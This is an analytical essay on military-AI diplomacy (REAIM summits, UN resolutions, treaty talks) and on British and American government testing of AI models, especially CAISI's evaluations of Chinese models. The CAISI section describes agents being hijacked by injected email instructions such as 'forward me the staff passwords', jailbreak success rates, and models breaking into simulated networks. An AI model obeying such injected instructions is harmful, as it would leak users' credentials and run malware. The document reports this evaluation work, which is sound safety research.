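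In October 2024, Kathleen Hicks announced that almost 60 nations had endorsed the Declaration. She added that shared values "set us apart from our strategic competitors" (Olay, 2024, *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use*).

That remark reveals a conflict between two purposes. If the Declaration is meant to prevent accidents, such as a Chinese drone firing on an American ship by mistake, it would do the most good if China signed it and complied. If it is meant to show that America and its friends are more trustworthy than their rivals, a Chinese signature would undermine that message. Officials can pursue both aims for a while, but whether they welcome or regret China's absence depends on which aim matters more to them.

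### From The Hague to A Coruña

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began as a project of the Netherlands and South Korea. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research institute, compares the three so far:

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
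| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by mid-2026 | No | No |

The drop in 2026 was even sharper at first. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists ten more that signed later.

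The text, which REAIM (2026) published in full, is more practical than a list of principles. It recommends that governments tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it, keep audit trails, report incidents and train operators before a system enters service. It also suggests setting up crisis communications with other countries, so that a general could find out whether an approaching drone swarm was an attack or a malfunction. It warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might arrive before methods for assuring it.

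But the document only invites states to act, and much of its wording is weak. States should "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command, and they need to share information only where this is consistent with national security. Even so, Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If so, some governments may have signed the earlier declarations only because they were vague.

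Several people at the summit said that tensions between the United States and Europe also made countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Of the 45 states on the Spanish list, 24 belong to NATO. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, are not on it. They may not have wanted to sign without the United States, or to appear to limit themselves while Russia did not. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, signed, as did Ukraine, which was at war with Russia.

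The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that careful testing makes an army stronger, because if that is true, an army should test whether or not the Russians do.

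I think Brekelmans was right about only some of the measures. Training operators to spot a machine's mistakes helps the army that does it. Showing a rival how you oversee your AI, or giving up a type of weapon, is much less attractive unless the rival does the same. A summit is most useful for this second kind of measure, which is also the hardest for governments to agree on.

### What happened to the commission's advice

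The A Coruña negotiators could draw on expert advice in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of a global commission that the Dutch foreign ministry had launched at the first summit. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission. Its 17 other members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Michael Horowitz, who ran the experiments on automation bias with Lauren Kahn.

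The title means that developers should build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage instead of checking for it at the end. For a targeting system, that would mean deciding what the operator needs to see before anyone designs the screen. The commissioners warned that rapid innovation often comes "at the cost of safe and responsible practices", whereas officials usually claim that safety and speed go together.

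According to RSIS, the A Coruña text reflects two of the five core recommendations: that states should base military AI on ethics and international law, and that national policies should guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. It leaves out the other three, which call for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to help countries with less capacity.

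Any government can carry out the two surviving recommendations alone and judge its own success. The three missing ones would have needed a treaty, an institution or money. RSIS doesn't find their absence surprising, since nuclear powers reject conditions on their arsenals and new forums are expensive to run.

### Why Washington and Beijing stayed out

The American position changed with the administration. Under President Biden, the United States endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul and voted for the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024. A year later it voted against a similar resolution. Its delegate told the UN committee on disarmament that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

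This doesn't fully explain why Washington also refused to sign at A Coruña, since that meeting was outside the UN and the delegate welcomed such talks. Human rights law may have been one obstacle. The A Coruña text includes it among the rules that states should uphold, and three months earlier the American delegate had rejected such law as irrelevant to military AI.

The same delegate called the United States "the gold standard" for the use of AI, including in the military. The delegate's evidence was that the Pentagon had been the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. American diplomats were still presenting the ethical principles as a national achievement two months before Hegseth's strategy left ethics out.

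China's reasons for not signing are less clear. It had called for human control of weapons in its 2021 position paper, and little in the A Coruña text contradicts that. RSIS mentions worsening relations with the United States, but the United States didn't sign either, so joining would have let China look more responsible than its rival while giving up little. Perhaps Beijing saw no benefit in promoting a forum led by American allies, since it prefers to work through the UN and was setting up its own AI organisation.

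### The Declaration's standing in Washington

The Trump administration doesn't appear to have withdrawn from the Political Declaration, but it seems to have little interest in it. In November 2025, the American delegate did not include the Declaration in a list of the country's achievements, although it had been Washington's main diplomatic initiative on military AI.

Some of the Pentagon's newer policies also fit badly with the declaration. The demand for "any lawful use" contracts goes against the spirit of measure H, and Hegseth's inclusion of testing in his list of "blockers" goes against the spirit of measure I. Neither policy is a clear breach, because the department can still define uses internally and decide that a short test is "appropriate". An ally that disagreed would have no procedure for complaining.

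The United States still formally endorses the declaration, but the commitment has not visibly restrained it. This weakens the case for such declarations, since the United States wrote this one and had the most reason to be seen keeping it.

### Votes and objections at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN General Assembly in 2024, where every country has a vote. The United Nations recorded a vote of 167 to 5 in favor of their second resolution in December 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists the opponents in committee as the United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. In *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), South Korea's government announced a third successful resolution.

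The main practical result of the 2025 resolution was a three-day discussion in Geneva, for which UN officials estimated extra costs of $77,600. The American delegate feared that the resolution would lead towards "centralized control" of AI. Such a discussion can eventually lead to a treaty, so the fear has some basis, but the discussion itself placed no controls on any country's weapons.

UN members discussed military AI in June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the participants considered options ranging from information exchanges to a binding ban on AI in targeting. Russia adamantly opposed any binding measure. The participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

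Some countries voted for the resolution despite serious objections. Mexico disliked the phrase "responsible use" because UN members had never agreed on what it meant, and the sponsors seemed to have decided its meaning in advance. It complained of an imbalance between countries that already have military AI and those that don't, and objected that talks among small groups of like-minded states were being presented as inclusive. It also wanted clear references to human control.

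Egypt, one of the countries helping with the text, shared that last concern and argued that the resolution shouldn't treat the opportunities of military AI as equal to the risks. A country more likely to face such weapons than to own them has good reason to take that view.

Iran, by contrast, called the idea of responsible application ambiguous and restrictive, and feared that a few countries would monopolise the technology. Russia complained of an "exclusively Western approach" and argued that AI could make weapons less prone to error. Other critics thought that "responsible" demanded too little, but these two suspected that it was a pretext for holding them back, so a better definition might satisfy Mexico but probably not Iran.

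Countries in the Global South have taken different positions. Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines and Senegal signed at A Coruña, while Mexico, Egypt and India did not.

Countries split differently over nuclear weapons. In 2025 the General Assembly also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to call for human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in voting against, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain, France and the United States had already pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they must have objected to other countries demanding this commitment, not simply to the principle.

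### Did declarations head off a treaty?

Many governments and campaigners want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have reason to distrust voluntary declarations, which let a government look responsible while avoiding a ban. Bode and Nadibaidze share this suspicion. An American summary of the Declaration's goals supports it, because one goal was to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI.

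Declarations don't seem to have weakened support for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states voting for a UN resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons in 2025, and 163 the following autumn (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Austria led the 2025 resolution a year and a half after agreeing to help chair a working group under the American Declaration, so it evidently did not see the two efforts as alternatives.

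Treaty talks have advanced too, though slowly. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, 2026, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

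After five days of talks in Geneva, 128 states agreed to draft an international instrument on "killer robots" over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 had backed negotiations on binding rules. The agreement left open whether the instrument would be binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing.

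The American Declaration is unlikely to explain why Russia and the United States refused, since Russia had never joined it and the United States was ignoring it by 2026. The forum they were using works by consensus, so a few determined states can weaken any text. At most, declarations may have made it easier for less determined governments to accept delay.

Defenders of declarations reply that they won support from states that would not have joined a treaty. This was true in 2023, when both China and the United States endorsed the Call to Action, but not by 2026, when neither would sign even a voluntary text.

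A better defence is that declarations cover more kinds of AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't apply to software that recommends targets to a person, and armies use much of their AI this way today. If too much reliance on such software contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, measure G of the Declaration, on resisting automation bias, was more relevant to it than a treaty would have been, though the United States had endorsed that measure years earlier.

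### Has a signature changed anything?

There is no clear public case of a government changing a military practice because it signed one of these texts. The United States based the Declaration on its own rules. NATO's members had agreed to similar principles in 2021, so their signatures added little. Britain issued its directive on military AI after endorsing the declarations, but the directive implements British principles from 2022.

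The influence of American methods is easier to find. Hicks said that allies were using the Pentagon's toolkits, and NATO adapted one of them. But those allies already worked with the Pentagon, so they might well have used the toolkits without a declaration.

Evidence that the declarations changed policy would be easiest to find in countries that had no policy on military AI when they signed, though a later change wouldn't prove much by itself. Japan signed at A Coruña, and its defence ministry now stresses human responsibility for AI, but a ministry that believes in human responsibility would probably stress it and support signing anyway. A researcher would need to compare endorsers with similar countries that didn't sign, or find a budget request or order that cites the declaration as its reason.

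Such documents may exist. An official in a small defence ministry who wants money for testing could find an international promise useful and might never say so publicly. Kenya's defence ministry commented on the commission's report before Kenya signed at A Coruña, which suggests that someone there was reading the drafts.

The A Coruña text says governments should consider naming a person, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work and deal with other countries. This would be easy to check, because anyone could write to the 45 governments and ask who that person is and what he or she has the power to stop.

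## Government AI safety institutes turned toward national security

The summits on military AI left nobody in charge of checking whether governments kept their promises. A separate series of summits, on AI in general, did better at first. Around the time of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test the most advanced models. Both were called the AI Safety Institute, but both governments have since removed "safety" from the name.

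The British institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce. Its staff were to test models, do research and share the results with other governments. They wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, how it affected society (including through bias), how well its safeguards worked, and whether people might lose control of it. The American institute had a broadly similar agenda and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement.

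Neither institute could demand access to a model or block its release. They depended on voluntary agreements, such as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024. In return, the companies had their models tested by government staff who know secrets about weapons that no company is allowed to see.

### Three days in February

In his speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, best known for its jibe about hand-wringing, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". But he took security seriously. In a passage that Abiri quotes, he accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Before the summit, Reuters reported that the American delegation would include nobody from the US AI Safety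 Institute.

A year later, the White House's science adviser told the next summit, in New Delhi, that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). According to MeriTalk, the summit declarations also shifted their emphasis, from safety and fair access at Bletchley to security, voluntary industry-led measures, and innovation in New Delhi.

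Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications rather than bias or freedom of speech. The government could hardly have planned this change in three days, and the institute had been testing whether models could help people with weapons and hacking from the start. Still, the timing made the change look like a concession to Washington, and it may partly have been one.

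The US AI Safety Institute changed more slowly but more extensively. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to research partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Subject | Britain since February 2025 | United States since June 2025 |
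|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Kept, with closer ties to defence and intelligence | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Kept | Not named among the centre's tasks |
| Bias against groups of people | No longer a focus | Not named among the centre's tasks |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | New team with the Home Office | No separate task |
| Rival countries' models | No new task, though it tests them | Added |
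| Defending national companies against foreign rules | No new task | Added |

Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is a sensible way to avoid wasting money on far-fetched risks, but a risk such as loss of control may become demonstrable only after somebody has looked for it. The British institute kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners including Canada, Amazon and Anthropic.

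### What CAISI found out about DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known work under its new name is its September 2025 study of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model alarmed American investors that January. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to research Chinese models and publish the results. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* described the plan as a strategy to maintain American dominance.

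CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

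The security results are more useful to a buyer. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its email, and a stranger sends a message containing the instruction "forward me the staff passwords", which a good agent would ignore. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions of this kind than agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a form of words that gets round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

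This testing is a real safety practice, because a hospital that read the results could decide not to give DeepSeek access to its email. Two of the other findings are weaker than they appear.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives as American ones. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. So an American who uses DeepSeek in English would encounter these narratives about twice as often as with an American model, but not very often with either. The questions covered only one government's propaganda, so the results don't measure which models are more neutral in general.

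CAISI based its claim that DeepSeek costs more on a comparison with GPT-5 mini. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini was 35 percent cheaper on average for the same results. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that it is one of the smaller American models. Choosing it was reasonable, because a sensible customer buys the cheapest model that does the job, but the comparison doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper.

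Lutnick drew much broader conclusions. He said in the press release that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested only one foreign company, DeepSeek, so its results don't apply to models from France, Canada or even other Chinese developers. Washington also didn't need the study to form its view of DeepSeek, since *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, had called the company a "profound threat" five months earlier.

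### Counting the months

Since then CAISI has published several more evaluations of Chinese models, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Date of evaluation | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best American models |
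| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, also called Z.ai) | July 2026 | Matches an American model released 6 months earlier; in hacking, one released 4 months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Well behind the best American models at hacking |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

CAISI (2026) uses a method from school exams to turn test results into months. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

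CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI then looks for the date when the best American model was at DeepSeek's level, which was about eight months earlier.

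CAISI's method is respectable, and it took precautions against skewing the results. It committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding Lutnick was unlikely to welcome.

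But a single ability score hides large differences between subjects. On one mathematics test, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a set of hacking puzzles, V4 scored an estimated 32, based on a sample of the puzzles, and GPT-5.5 scored 71. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight. A score based mostly on mathematics would show a much shorter lag, and one based mostly on hacking would probably show a longer one.

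The choice of benchmarks has also drawn complaints. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier. Much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's comes from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of them partly or wholly private. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that sceptics on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, objected to these tests and pointed to a popular thread that called NIST's work on DeepSeek a "hit piece". That seems unfair to the testers, because a private test is the best protection against a model that has seen the answers in training. But outsiders have to trust CAISI when they can't see the tests, and its parent department's press releases about dominance make that harder.

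The tone of the technical reports has become calmer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model's security "mixed". None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, but it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. CAISI also warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Neither this report nor the one on V4 tested for party narratives. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking did, and found that the model followed about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

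### A week in July

The value of government testing was clearest in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the newest American models in a public ranking of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

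Within a week, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts, while the best American models managed it 20 times on average. Allowing for luck, Kimi's true success rate on such tasks is unlikely to be above about 7 percent. In a simulated attack on a small company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

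The study disclosed most of its limits. The results were preliminary, and Kimi's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so they measured what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do. The comparison is harder to check because, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the study didn't name the top American models, whose average score was 76.2 percent against Kimi's 32.2.

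Fedasiuk could still be right about coding or general knowledge, which the testers did not examine. But their results provided some good evidence that the best hacking tools were not yet available to everyone for free.

It is a little odd to call this a Chinese failure, though, because a model that can't break into a company's systems is safer to give away. The British and American testers used the same score to measure both how dangerous a model is and how far its country has advanced in AI. A government that wants to win will be tempted to read a high score for its own models as good news.

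### Heads we restrict, tails we restrict

Chinese models soon got better at hacking, though. On 17 September CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, much like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted in April. The company also found that simple tricks got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Because Anthropic sells a competing product, the Claude result deserves an independent test.

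In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited both findings in a joint report with the select committee on China. It concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. By the committees' own account, GLM-5.3 came five months after Mythos Preview, so the lag had not changed much. But a model five months behind could now do more, which would be alarming whichever country gave such a model away.

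The committees compared Chinese AI to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. Two of their recommendations, finding out which models companies are running and sharing information about threats, are sensible safety measures. A third, building an American alternative, is industrial policy, and an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as easy to strip of its safeguards.

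Daniel Remler went further in Just Security in August. He used CAISI's reports to argue for more testing and for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers", but only the argument for testing follows from the reports. He also summarized the reports as showing significant vulnerabilities and deep ideological alignment with the Party. That is accurate for the DeepSeek study but not for the results on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking or Kimi K2's answers in English.

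In 2025 officials argued that Americans should avoid Chinese models because they performed poorly, but by late 2026 the argument was that the models were too capable. Both descriptions can be true of different models at different times, and a capable model with weak safeguards is more dangerous than a less capable one. But if measurements of capability lead to the same policy whatever they show, they probably didn't persuade anyone to adopt it.

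### What the security label paid for

The name change seems to have done little harm to the British institute's technical work and may have helped it. The institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American institute always had less money, with about $10 million from Congress for 2024. This may be one reason CAISI has used its British partner's simulated networks.

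The testers also still have access to models. They could switch off the safeguards of American models only because the companies let them, but they don't need permission for Chinese models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on machines it rented.

UK AISI's results in 2026 would have justified its funding under either name. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. By July, four publicly released closed models had done it, and Kimi K3 had succeeded once in ten attempts. That month, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. This estimate is useful to a company's security staff because if a closed model can break into networks like theirs today, they have perhaps half a year before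 anyone can download a model that does the same.

On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

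The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Alert staff at a real company might well have caught them. But complete success on the hard network came eight months after the first success on the easy one, so it would be rash to rely on staff to stop such attacks for long.

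The institute concluded that its result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" and decides what to do when a model meets it, which Khlaaf and Myers West would call safety revisionism. The government can measure the level of risk very well but has no say over it.

The security mandate protected testing that a defence minister would want anyway, but not work on bias. Recruitment software that rejects women doesn't threaten national security, so neither institute now has much reason to examine it. The EU's rules for such software don't apply until December 2027.

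### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The Trump administration has returned to AI safety in its own way. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) Reuters reported the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

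These promises are more definite than those most of the governments at A Coruña were willing to make. In a few weeks anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. The promises also come from a White House that describes its AI policy almost entirely in terms of winning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists among the administration's achievements agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on the military's classified networks, and a June order meant to keep the United States "the global leader in AI innovation".

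The commitments can still matter, because a government that wants its companies to dominate the world market has a selfish reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin their reputation. The audits might also find real faults. But the desire for dominance probably explains why the accord doesn't limit the companies' speed.

Secrecy could be a bigger problem. The June order also led to a confidential, voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced models. In September a coalition asked President Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that objected to a confidential process giving the government priority access to such models. Officials have a case for hiding test details that hackers could learn from, but it is harder to see why they need to hide the rules for deciding which models to test.

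The deadlines are also in a peculiar order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies will presumably pay these auditors. Listed companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but those accountants work to published standards and answer to a regulator that can fine them. An AI auditor who signs a contract this December won't know the minimum standards the client must meet, and the client can replace a strict auditor with a less strict one.
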